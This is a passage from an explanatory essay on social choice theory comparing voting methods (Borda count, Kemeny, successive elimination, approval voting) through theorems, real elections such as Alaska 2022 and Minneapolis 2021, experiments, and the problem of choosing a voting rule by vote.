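Finally, there may be no correct answer to estimate. Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, argues that voters in an election say what they want, whereas jurors decide questions of fact. Voters aren't asked which candidate would do most for the public's well-being over the next four years, and a sincere voter may support someone for unrelated reasons. If so, a jury theorem concerns a question that voters weren't asked. Horn thinks an election result is correct if a fair procedure has counted equal votes accurately, but he accepts that more than one procedure can meet this standard.

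### What rational choice requires

In 1955 John Harsanyi published an argument that doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Those preferences can then be represented by numbers called utilities, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. He required the group's preferences to satisfy the same axioms. He also imposed a Pareto condition, which says that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

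From these premises Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The Pareto condition implies that a lottery's value to the group can depend only on its expected utility to each member. The expected utility axioms imply that an even gamble between two lotteries must have a value exactly halfway between theirs, both for each member and for the group, and the corresponding rule holds for other odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities meets this requirement for every gamble, though a constant may be added without affecting any choice. If the group must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

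The theorem therefore excludes some alternatives to summing utilities, such as choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Whoever gets the dose, the lower utility is 0. If a coin toss decides, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5, so a group that ranks options by the lowest expected utility prefers the toss to giving the dose to either patient outright. That preference violates the expected utility axioms, under which a gamble cannot be better than both of its possible results.

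It is open to dispute whether this counts against the minimum or against the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin can be better than handing the dose to one patient, because it gives both a fair chance. On this view, a group has a reason to break an axiom that may be sensible for one person choosing alone. Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. If they don't, the sum in the theorem is not a sum of welfare.

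Someone who accepts every premise still has to find the weights. In the earlier example, policy X gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and policy Y gives each of them 5. With equal weights, X wins by 19 to 15, but if person 3 has a weight above 2 and the others have a weight of 1, Y wins. The theorem permits both sets of weights. The scale for each person's utilities is arbitrary, so equal weights are fair only if someone can make the comparisons of welfare between people that Arrow rejected.

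### Symmetry and the Borda count

The mathematician Donald Saari has argued that the Borda count is the right method for combining rankings, and that its rivals have flaws that can be shown mathematically. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) describes one of his results about positional methods, which award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. The Borda count is the only positional method that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser, an option that loses all its one-to-one contests. Plurality is also a positional method, and on the 55 ballots from York College it elected option a, the Condorcet loser, over option e, the Condorcet winner.

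That result gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to methods that are not positional, such as Kemeny's. Saari argues for that preference from the idea that some groups of ballots cancel out. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, we can pair off 40 from each side, and the remaining five decide the election for Sally. Saari proposes two cancellations for ballots with more options. The first removes two voters with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. The second removes a set of voters whose rankings form a complete rotation, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each option appears once in each place, so none seems to have an advantage. Anyone who accepts both cancellations must also accept the Borda count.

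Condorcet's own example shows how much the second one matters. His 81 voters include ten complete rotations of the ranking Peter, Paul, Jack and one of Peter, Jack, Paul. Removing these 33 voters leaves 20 who rank the candidates Peter, Paul, Jack and 28 who rank them Paul, Peter, Jack. Paul now beats Peter head to head and still has the higher Borda score. Saari regards Peter's original majority of one as an illusion produced by ballots that should have cancelled out.

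Everyone Saari asked agreed that a rotation should be a tie, according to a SIAM News article quoted on a critic's web page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. But someone can agree that three voters who form a rotation are tied among themselves without agreeing that they should have no effect in a larger electorate. The Kemeny method also treats a rotation on its own as a tie between its three rankings.

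In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Risse (2005) concentrates on this second cancellation. The method he defends against Saari selects the same rankings as Kemeny's. In a rotation of Peter, Paul, Jack, two of the three voters prefer Peter to Paul. Removing these three ballots leaves each candidate's standing across the ballots unchanged, but takes away two votes for Peter over Paul and only one for Paul over Peter. The removal is therefore neutral if the method is meant to measure support for each candidate, but biased if it is meant to find the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes. Saari has to assume the first purpose to justify the cancellation, and a supporter of Condorcet has no reason to grant that assumption. Risse concludes that there is "no neutral way of looking at 'the data'".

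Saari also argues that pairwise votes discard the information that voters are rational. Three voters with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce the same pairwise totals as a group in which one voter ranks the options A, B, C; another ranks them C, B, A; and the third irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A method that uses only the totals must give both groups the same result. Risse agrees that this matters if some voters have cyclical preferences, but such voters have no rankings to submit, and the Borda count needs rankings. If everyone does have a ranking, a supporter of the Kemeny method is as entitled as Saari to assume this.

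More generally, Risse thinks it is a mistake to reject a method because it has an odd consequence or breaks a plausible axiom without first asking whether its supporters have good reasons to accept this. Saari objects, for example, that when 17,000 voters are evenly balanced between two rankings, adding one voter can move a candidate from the top of the Kemeny ranking to the bottom. Risse answers that a single vote can always decide a close majority contest, so a majoritarian will not find this shocking. Supporters of the Borda count can defend it in the same way. Adding a new option can change which of two existing options has the higher Borda score, but the philosopher Michael Dummett replied that this is inherent in a method that uses the number of options between two others as a rough measure of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other.

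Risse believes that the Borda count and Condorcet's method are both reasonable, and his article refutes neither. Saari's theorems remain true, and they are useful to a group that has decided to measure support for candidates. According to *Condorcet vs. Borda in light of a dual majoritarian approach* (2011), which method is better depends partly on the subjective weight given to the drawbacks of each.

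### Letting the ballots choose the method

Berker and colleagues try to avoid such weightings by letting the ballots select the method. They call a procedure that does this a rule-picking rule, and theirs, Aggregation by Consistency, has three steps:

1. Divide the voters into two groups at random, as if the vote had taken place twice.
2. Apply each method on a list of acceptable candidates to both groups, and count the pairs of options that its two rankings put in opposite orders. A tie in either ranking counts as half a disagreement.
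3. Choose the method with the least disagreement, averaged over many random divisions.

Suppose two voters rank three options a > b > c, two rank them a > c > b, and two rank them b > c > a. The candidate methods are plurality and veto, which ranks options by how few voters put them last. Nobody puts c first, so under plurality neither group can rank c above a or b. A group can only tie c with one of them, when all of that option's first places fall in the other group. The two groups can therefore put only a and b in opposite orders, and their average disagreement is at most 1.3125 of the three pairs. Under veto, each option has two last places overall, so an option with more last places than another in one group has fewer in the other. The groups therefore either rank each pair in opposite orders or both tie it, and the average disagreement is at least 1.5. The procedure selects plurality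 because first places carry more information here than last places.

Berker and colleagues also state axioms for rule-picking rules. If every voter's ranking is reversed, the selected scoring method should be reversed too, so that plurality becomes veto. If every order of the options below first place is equally common, so that only the first places on the ballots carry information, the procedure should select plurality. Their own procedure satisfies both axioms. Procedures that choose whichever method gives voters the most total utility fail the second, because on such ballots all the scoring methods give the same ranking and therefore the same utility.

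But the procedure can select the same method for two separate electorates and a different one when they vote together. It can also harm an option that gains support, because the new ballots may lead it to select another method. Berker and colleagues prove that any rule-picking rule that treats voters equally has the first problem if it satisfies both axioms, and the second if it satisfies the reversal axiom. Both problems were rare in their experiments.

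Computation is a further obstacle when the list contains every positional method. Even deciding whether one of them makes two given groups agree completely is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With a short list of simple methods, a computer can try each in turn. Berker and colleagues usually used ten random divisions, and each experiment took three hours or less on a laptop.

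The first test of the procedure used artificial rankings with a known correct order. When the errors followed a model like Condorcet's, the Kemeny method was both the most consistent and the closest to the correct order. When they followed the Plackett-Luce model, the maximum likelihood method for that model did best on both measures. So when a correct order exists, consistency can be a good guide to it, even if the procedure isn't given the correct noise model.

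On real data, the best method varied. For 119 proposals for telescope time, each scored by six to eight reviewers, taking the mean score gave the most consistent results. On a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings, the mean's disagreement was 0.364, compared with 0.371 for the median, 0.409 for the highest score and 0.444 for the lowest. The difference between the mean and the median is much smaller than the disagreement that remains under either, which suggests that more reviewers would help these applicants more than a better formula. In a larger set of telescope reviews, where each reviewer ranked ten proposals, the Borda count did well. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank, which others had considered, made the results less consistent.

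Formula One changed its points table in 2003 and again in 2010, and both changes made the season's ranking of drivers more consistent. Berker and colleagues also examined 25 American city elections that used successive elimination. In 21 of them, at least one method gave no disagreement, though it was not always the same method. In some elections, successive elimination was the least consistent. These comparisons cover the full ranking of candidates, but a city electing one mayor may not care whether the order of the losers is stable.

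The telescope reviews suggest that preferring consistency can itself be a value judgment. Taking the highest score is less consistent than taking the mean because it depends on a single reviewer, but a funder might still choose it to give a chance to unusual projects with one passionate advocate. Formula One might likewise accept a less stable ranking to give drivers a stronger incentive to win races. Consistency matters to both, since neither wants funding or a championship to depend on luck, but it competes with their other aims.

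The list of acceptable methods also contains value judgments. A method that ignores the ballots and always returns the same ranking is consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude it by requiring neutrality, and they count ties as half a disagreement so that a method cannot succeed by declaring everything tied. Neutrality and anonymity still allow a method that turns every Borda ranking upside down. This method is exactly as consistent as the Borda count, because reversing two rankings leaves the number of disagreements between them unchanged. Nobody would want to use it, but because it defies the voters, not because it is unstable. Most groups will easily accept restrictions that exclude such methods, but whoever draws up the rest of the list has more room to influence the result.

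### Where facts can settle the choice

The factual case for a method is strongest when the members share a goal and can check their answers. Young mentions company directors who all want to maximise long-run profits but disagree about whom to appoint as chief executive. But they make such appointments rarely and never see how the rejected candidates would have done, so they have little evidence about whose judgment deserves more weight. A central bank committee is better placed, because it makes similar decisions repeatedly and can compare its members' forecasts with actual inflation.

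Mulligan thinks that most, and perhaps all, political disagreements are about questions that citizens believe have correct answers. He cites evidence that driving on the left leads to fewer accidents, so even the choice of which side of the road to drive on, which looks like a pure convention, may have a correct answer. He also suggests that people who disagree about rights and liberty all want the just policy, and that this thin agreement is enough to make their dispute a search for the truth. Even if he is right, the agreement isn't enough to determine which method they should use. The jury theorem requires voters who are right more than half the time, and nobody can check who has been right about justice without first settling what justice requires. Mulligan also believes that some political contexts have no single good to pursue, in which case a method has nothing to optimise.

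Horn's example of eight people choosing a soda for a party is at the other extreme. They can't be mistaken about what they want to drink, and different methods could select different sodas, each with a reasonable defence. Horn would have them use approval voting, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable. A record of past parties might show which sodas people finished, but it couldn't settle whether the group should buy the one most of them love or the one nobody minds.

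## The view that rival methods make the outcome arbitrary

When nothing settles which method to use, the losers can often point out that they would have won under another respectable method. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used this point to argue that a vote cannot show what the people want, because the result depends partly on a method that nobody can show to be the right one.

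### Riker's argument

By populism Riker did not mean a style of politics. He meant the ideal that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy", a definition that Econlib's *What Is Populism?* quotes from his book. His argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable methods can give different results from the same ballots.
2. Every method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, so none is uniquely right.
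3. Majorities can cycle, and when they do, whoever sets the agenda can decide the result.
4. Outsiders see the result but not the voters' true preferences, so they cannot tell which results owe something to the method or to manipulation.
5. Therefore nobody can read a result as the will of the people.

Arrow's theorem supports the second premise. Two American elections, both much later than the book, illustrate the first and third. In 2009, three familiar methods would have given Burlington, Vermont, three different mayors. The city elected Bob Kiss by successive elimination. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić 2026) reports that Kurt Wright would have won under plurality and that Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner.

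In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the three strongest candidates formed a cycle. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won under the city's rule of successive elimination. Suppose the voters had instead held two one-to-one contests, with the winner of the first facing the remaining candidate. The candidate left out of the first contest would always have won the second. For example, if Arab and Gordon had met first, Arab would have won and then lost to Worlobah. An official who knew the preferences and could set the order of the contests could therefore have picked any of the three.

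If Riker is right, publishing the method does little to help. Anyone in Burlington could look up the rule and confirm that Kiss had won under it. But this shows only that the city followed one acceptable rule among several, and it gives Montroll's supporters no reason why the city should use that one. Announcing the order of votes in advance can prevent some manipulation, but it doesn't make that order better than the alternatives.

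Riker did want openness of another kind. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), he hoped for citizens "aware of the emptiness of the populist interpretation of voting", though he thought that spreading such an arcane theory would take generations. His main defence against populism was constitutional limits on government. He still valued elections, for the more modest reason that they let voters remove officials. His own argument may undermine this reason, because an official who loses under one method might have won under another. A supporter could reply that even an unreliable threat of removal keeps officials careful.

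### Instability and ambiguity

In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017), List reports that Riker's negative interpretation has lost support, although List thinks it hard to deny that no single method is best for every purpose. List also cites a distinction that Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn drew in 1986 between two of Riker's charges against voting, which may need separate answers. Riker argues that voting is unstable, because in a cycle a majority always prefers something else to the result, and that it is ambiguous, because the result depends on the procedure and every procedure has defects.

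Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) attacks Riker's evidence. Riker supported his theory with episodes from American history, several of them from the decades before the Civil War. One was the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Riker believed that the House of Representatives had cyclical preferences on the proposal, but Mackie disputed the rankings that Riker attributed to its members. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie also argues that Riker's accounts of the period are mistaken. *Can Populism Be Defended?* calls *Democracy Defended* a powerful indictment of how Riker's school handled empirical claims.

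Disputes over such episodes are hard to settle, because legislators vote on one motion at a time and historians have to guess how each legislator would have ranked all the options. This is a bigger problem for Riker than for Mackie, because Riker needs the guesses to be right to show that cycles have shaped political history, and not just that they could.

Christian List and others answer the charge of instability differently, arguing that discussion before a vote can remove the conditions for a cycle. Black's theorem rules out cycles when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Members can still disagree sharply about what to do, because they need to agree only on how the options line up.

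List describes three steps by which deliberation might produce this agreement. People first recognize what their dispute is about, for example a trade-off between the economy and the environment. They then agree where each option falls on that scale, and finally each person settles on a preferred position.

He and three colleagues tested the idea with Deliberative Polls, in which researchers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of discussion, and then repeat the interview. The data covered nine polls and 13 issues, from energy provision in Texas to the future of the monarchy in Australia. For each issue, the researchers measured the proportion of participants whose rankings fitted a common line. This proportion tended to be higher after the discussion than before, and it increased more among participants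 who came away better informed.

The increase was also larger for issues that people had thought less about, such as energy, than for issues on which they already held firm views, such as the monarchy. This partly supports Riker, who accepted that a shared dimension would prevent cycles but expected to find one only on "issues of minor importance". List adds that it is an open question whether the effect would extend to a whole electorate.

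Cycles may be unlikely even without deliberation. Theorists often calculate their probability by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. List explains that this assumption maximizes the probability of a cycle. If voters are even slightly more likely to hold some rankings than others, in a suitable pattern, the probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

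But single-peaked preferences do not prevent ambiguity, as the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives showed. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns 2025) lists the ballots. If we place Begich between Peltola and Palin, a voter's preferences are single-peaked unless they rank Begich last. Of the 132,592 voters who ranked at least two candidates, only 8,377, or 6%, did so. There was no cycle, and Begich won head to head against Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434 and against Palin by 101,241 to 63,709. But he had the fewest first choices, so successive elimination removed him first, and Peltola won. A method that elects whoever beats every rival head to head would have chosen Begich.

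### How often methods disagree on real ballots

Riker's premises concern what can happen. His charge of ambiguity applies to a particular result only if other reasonable methods would have produced a different one. Researchers can now check this because many places publish ranked ballots.

Cycles are rare in public elections. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections that they examined. But on a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll, only 74% of 22,309 polls had one. The polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 ballots for nine options, and with so few voters, ties alone can prevent any option from winning all its contests. Votes in committees and clubs are probably more like these polls than like public elections, so the election figures may not apply to them.

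When a Condorcet winner exists, other methods usually elect it, though they are not guaranteed to. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 comparison of methods on American ranked ballots, by David McCune and a co-author, in which every pair of methods agreed on the winner in the large majority of elections. Agreement was lowest, at about 76%, between plurality and a version of the Borda count. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 American elections in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* and rarely saw the theoretical flaws of successive elimination. The exception was that many ballots ran out of ranked candidates before the final round, which often left the winner without a true majority.

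Methods are much more likely to disagree when a contest has no clear favourite. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports how often pairs of methods chose the same winner across a large collection of elections. Agreement rates were between 27 and 48 percentage points lower in elections without a Condorcet winner (an option that beats each of the others head to head by a strict majority) than in the whole collection. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes that with three candidates, successive elimination fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first choices, as happened to Begich.

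Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport (1993), in *An empirical evaluation of six voting procedures*, studied 37 elections in British trade unions, professional associations and non-profit organisations. They used seven criteria from social choice theory to compare six procedures: two versions of plurality, approval voting, the Borda count, a form of successive elimination and its multi-seat counterpart. One version of plurality did worse than the rest, and they found no significant difference among the other five. This is limited evidence that the methods agree, because two methods can score equally well on such criteria while electing different people, and 37 elections are too few to reveal small differences.

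Evidence from real ballots has not produced agreement on which method is best either. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* covers about 4,000 elections and found that successive elimination and Condorcet methods performed best. Fox and Bruyns prefer versions of the Borda count because a candidate can lose under successive elimination by gaining support. They accept that these versions have other failures more often.

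### The same winner in a different order

Methods that pick the same winner may rank the other candidates differently. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) compares five methods on a 2022 council election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, and all five rank the same candidate first. Another candidate comes second if each voter's top three choices count as approvals, but last under plurality and under the multi-seat form of successive elimination that Scotland uses. Most Scottish wards elect three or four councillors. If three seats went to the top three, that candidate would win a seat under the approval method but not under the other four.

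The Social Choice and Welfare Society, an association of specialists in this field, had a similar result in its own council election. In 2016, 63 voters chose eight members from 12 candidates by approval voting, and the eight with the most approvals won. Laslier and Rachidi (2017), in *A multi-winner election*, recounted the ballots under five other rules. Six candidates won a seat every time, a seventh won under every rule but one, and one candidate never won. The results differed only in the last places. Candidate H took the eighth seat under the society's rule with 29 approvals, one more than candidate I.

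Under proportional approval voting, candidate I replaces candidate H. This rule credits a voter with one point for the first council member they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, which helps voters who would otherwise have few representatives. Another rule counts only how many voters approve at least half the council. It produces a tie between two councils, one of which includes the candidate with the fewest approvals (20). *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) also finds, in larger sets of ranked elections, that when multi-seat rules disagree, the groups they elect often differ by a single person.

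Whether the order below first place matters depends on what people use it for. During the 2002 French presidential election, researchers set up experimental polling stations beside the official ones in two towns and asked voters to mark every candidate they approved of among the 16. Baujard and Igersheim's *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* reports the 2,587 valid ballots and national estimates that correct for who chose to take part. Jacques Chirac came first under both methods. In the official first round, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right came second with 16.9% and Lionel Jospin third with 16.2%, so Le Pen went through to the runoff. On the approval estimates, Jospin was second with 32.9% and Le Pen fourth with 25.1%, so a runoff between the top two would have been Chirac against Jospin.

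### Elections and experiments with different winners

Baujard and Igersheim ran a similar experiment in 2007, with 2,813 valid ballots from six polling stations in three towns. Nicolas Sarkozy led the official first round with 31.2%, ahead of Ségolène Royal with 25.9% and the centrist François Bayrou with 18.8%, and went on to win the presidency. The national estimates for approval voting put Bayrou first with 42.8%, followed by Royal with 41.6% and Sarkozy with 35.9%.

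However, Bayrou came second on the approval ballots in all three towns, behind Royal in two and Sarkozy in the other. He led only after the researchers adjusted for participation and for differences between the towns and the rest of France, and his lead of 1.2 points is small for estimates of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that approval voting would have made Bayrou a much stronger candidate, but weaker evidence that he would have become president.

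*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of 2,347 people in the United States, taken in the days before the 2016 presidential election. Respondents voted by plurality, approval voting, successive elimination and range voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 5 and the highest total wins. About half of them chose among the four main nominees, and Hillary Clinton won under every method. The rest chose among nine candidates, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic nomination to Clinton. Clinton still won under plurality and successive elimination, but Sanders won under range voting, with an average score of 2.72 to Clinton's 2.32. Under approval voting, Clinton had 39.8% and Sanders 39.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

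Those respondents filled in a new ballot for each method, so some of the disagreement could come from how they used the ballots. Igersheim and colleagues also asked them how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, on the same scale from 0 to 5, and applied several methods to the answers. Sanders had the highest total, won the Borda count and was the Condorcet winner, while plurality and successive elimination again chose Clinton. Every method used the same answers, so the different winners came from the methods alone. Such a survey cannot show what would have happened under other rules, because parties and candidates would have campaigned differently.

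Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, went further and designed the preferences themselves. They ran three experiments with 5,820 participants in total, who earned money according to which option won. In one version, voters belonged to three groups of equal size and had five options:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours group 1 | 95 | 55 | 45 | 195 |
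| Favours group 2 | 45 | 95 | 55 | 195 |
| Favours group 3 | 55 | 45 | 95 | 195 |
| Equal | 65 | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| Efficient | 90 | 80 | 40 | 210 |

In the first experiment, 180 people voted in electorates of six. Under plurality, an option that favoured a single group won 54% of the time. Approval voting most often selected the efficient option (58%), and the Borda count most often selected the equal one (65%). The second experiment repeated this with a single electorate of 1,200, in which the same people voted under all three methods with the same money at stake. Plurality elected an option that favoured one group, approval voting chose the efficient option over the equal one by 692 approvals to 655, and the Borda count chose the equal option by 2,786 points to 2,592.

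When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier changed the payoffs so that only one group gained from the efficient option, approval voting selected the equal option instead. The third experiment, with 3,240 people in electorates of 30, also included groups of unequal size. When the groups had eight, nine and 13 members and the payoffs were the original ones, options that favoured one group won 93% of the plurality elections, while the other two methods usually selected the equal option.

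These experiments do not show how often methods disagree in practice, since Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier deliberately built societies without a majority. They are more useful for testing whether the outcomes are arbitrary. Riker is right that the voters' preferences alone did not determine the result, but the results did not vary at random. Plurality tended to favor the options that one group liked best, and the Borda count tended to favor the option that nobody ranked very low. A group that knows this can choose a method for the kind of result it tends to produce, and can defend that choice with reasons. The outcome then depends on a value judgment, which is a much less damaging conclusion than that the outcome is meaningless.

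### Reporting the result under several methods

The practical response to this evidence is sensitivity analysis, which means running the same profile through several methods to see whether the result depends on the method. The Alaska ballots show what a report might contain:

| Method | Peltola | Begich | Palin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75,756 | 53,834 | 59,010 | Peltola |
| Successive elimination, final round | 91,244 | Out | 86,175 | Peltola |
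| Borda count | 186,857 | 211,643.5 | 167,299.5 | Begich |
| One-to-one contests won | 1 | 2 | 0 | Begich |

In the Borda totals, when a ballot names only one candidate, the other two share the remaining point equally, a practice Fox and Bruyns favour. A two-round runoff would have the same two finalists as successive elimination if voters kept to their rankings.

The choice between Peltola and Begich depended on the method, but Palin lost under all the methods compared. Riker's argument omits this distinction. Even if no method is uniquely right, some results are wrong by every standard anyone has proposed, and a candidate who wins by all of them has a claim to office that does not depend on the choice of rule.

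Such a report also weakens Riker's claim that outsiders cannot tell which results to distrust. For this purpose, publishing the ballots is more useful than publishing the method. Anyone with the ballots from Minneapolis's 2021 council race can find that it had a cycle, which the rule alone does not show. They still cannot be sure that the ballots were sincere, or that voters would have filled them in the same way under another rule. Laslier and Rachidi state that their recount assumes the same approvals under every rule. In the American survey, 51% ranked Clinton above Sanders on the ballots for successive elimination, while 54% preferred Sanders to Clinton in the honest ratings.

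A group that wants to report results under several methods has to plan ahead, because the Borda method needs rankings, which first-choice and approval ballots do not record. The group should also fix the list of alternative methods before the vote. Otherwise an official could report only the methods that confirm the result, and a losing candidate could search for one that overturns it. One method must remain binding, or the report will start a second dispute about who won. In Alaska, for example, Peltola won under the state's rule, regardless of the Borda totals.

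The same approach works for decisions without candidates. In Schneider's example, the value of relieving extreme pain was considerably higher when based on the mean of the public's answers than on the median. A health agency could check whether a treatment for such pain justifies its cost at each figure. If it does at both, the agency can approve the treatment without settling which average is fairer. If it does only at the higher figure, the agency knows that its decision depends on how much weight it gives to the minority who rated extreme pain as especially bad, and can tell the public so.

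## The view that the people bound by a method should choose it

A group can run its ballots through several methods to see whether the choice of method matters. If it does, the group still needs to settle on one binding method. If choosing that method is a value judgment, an obvious proposal is to let the people bound by it make that judgment. Members who vote to use the Borda count impose it only on those they outvote, rather than on everyone, as a chair who chose it alone would.

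*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) lists three national referendums on which voting method to use. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over the existing majority system. In 1993, just under 54% of New Zealand's voters chose to replace plurality with a mixed system that includes proportional representation. In 2011, 67.9% of British voters kept plurality and rejected successive elimination. The ballots did not ask voters to choose the method for deciding the referendum itself.

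### The regress

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this difficulty in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about constitutions. They wrote that once a group votes on its voting rule, it has to ask, "How is the rule itself chosen?" A vote on the rule needs a second rule, a vote on the second rule needs a third, and so on without end.

Seth Baum argues that AI designers cannot leave standing, measurement and aggregation to the process itself, which is a case of the same regress. He accepts that a process can reconsider these questions later, but how it does so depends on how someone first set it up. The view that the people bound by a method should choose it is already a position on standing, and no vote can fully satisfy it. A constitution may bind future generations, who cannot vote, and children under 15, who generally cannot vote and make up about a quarter of the world's population.

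Agreement can also be harder to reach on a method than on an option. Dietrich (2005) points out in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* that there may be more methods than options, and that methods are more complicated, so a group that cannot agree on a method is unlikely to agree on how to choose one. Even if it does, the chosen method may have won narrowly and be almost as controversial as its rivals.

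Suppose that in a club of 100 members, 60 prefer simple majority and 40 prefer a two-thirds rule, under which any change needs at least 67 votes. The club will keep whichever rule it started with, because the 40 are too few to replace simple majority and the 60 are too few to replace the two-thirds rule.

The same thing happens whenever between 50 and 66 members prefer simple majority. If 67 or more did, they could abolish the two-thirds rule by a two-thirds vote, and if 49 or fewer did, their opponents could abolish simple majority by a simple majority vote.

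### Methods that would select themselves

A stricter test might break the deadlock. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) asks which methods would select themselves if the group used them to choose among methods. He assumes that voters know how everyone ranks the options and judge a method only by the option it would elect. A method is universally self-selective if it selects itself from every finite set of neutral methods that includes it.

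On the 55 ballots from York College, plurality elects a, the runoff b, successive elimination c, the Borda count d and Condorcet's test e. If those voters choose among the five methods, someone who ranks a first will rank plurality first, someone who ranks b first will rank the runoff first, and so on. The rankings are the same as in the original election, with each candidate replaced by the method that elects it. Each method therefore selects itself when it is used to count the vote on methods.

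Suppose the voters compare only plurality, which elects a, and Condorcet's test, which elects e. With two options, plurality is simple majority, and most of the voters prefer e to a, so plurality selects Condorcet's test over itself. The runoff, successive elimination and the Borda count lose to Condorcet's test in the same way, because e beats every other option one-on-one. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves the general result. As long as some option beats every other by a strict majority, electing that option is the only method that selects itself in all such comparisons, treats voters and options equally, and elects any option that everyone ranks first.

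When majorities form a cycle, this method has no winner to elect. Majorities formed a cycle among the three leading candidates in the 2021 Minneapolis council race. Whichever of them a method elected, a majority preferred one of the other two and would have voted for a method that elected that person. Koray proved that if voters can have any strict rankings, dictatorships are the only universally self-selective methods that are neutral and elect any candidate whom every voter ranks first.

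Koray's test is not fully neutral between methods. Koray also showed that a method of this kind passes the test if and only if it satisfies the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Supporters of the Borda count already reject independence, so they have no reason to accept a test that requires it. Passing the test is also not a reason to adopt a method, since a dictatorship passes only because the dictator is content with it.

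The theorem also depends on allowing almost any method as a candidate. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) considers a constitution that first excludes inefficient methods, and finds that some non-trivial methods then select themselves. But someone has to write that constitution, and the members cannot write it using a method they have not yet chosen.

### Rules that would survive a vote

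Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, set a weaker test than Koray's, since the existing rule has to avoid defeat but doesn't have to win a contest. In their model, a group will vote on whether to replace the status quo with some change, and its voting rule is the number of votes that a change needs. When members consider the rule, they don't yet know which side they will take. Each has some probability of favouring change, and each wants the best chance of getting their way. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule has enough supporters to be adopted under the existing one.

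Majority rule is self-stable if all members have the same probability of favouring change, and it is the only self-stable rule if the number of members is also odd. This holds even if that probability is only 1%. However the group divides, each member is more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger camp to win.

Members can vote to replace majority rule when they differ in how likely they are to want change. Suppose four members of a committee of ten have a 1% chance of wanting change and the other six have a 99% chance. Under majority rule, a change needs six votes. The eager six would like to lower this threshold to four, and they have just enough votes to do it. But four votes are then enough to change the rule again, so the cautious four can raise the threshold to eight, which they like best, and the six can no longer lower it. The only self-stable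 thresholds, meaning those that would survive a vote held under them, are seven and eight.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose that in a group of five, three members want a change to need two votes, one wants it to need three and one wants it to need four. If the threshold is three votes, the three members who want two can lower it. If the threshold is two votes, the other two members can raise it to three.

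A separate rule for amendments can solve this problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is self-stable in every group. The more familiar combination of majority rule and a two-thirds requirement for amendments can fail to be self-stable. If 11 of 16 members are very eager for change and five are very reluctant, the 11 will want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority, and they can do so because they make up just over two-thirds of the group.

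Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, a smaller share than school bonds need under the new rule.

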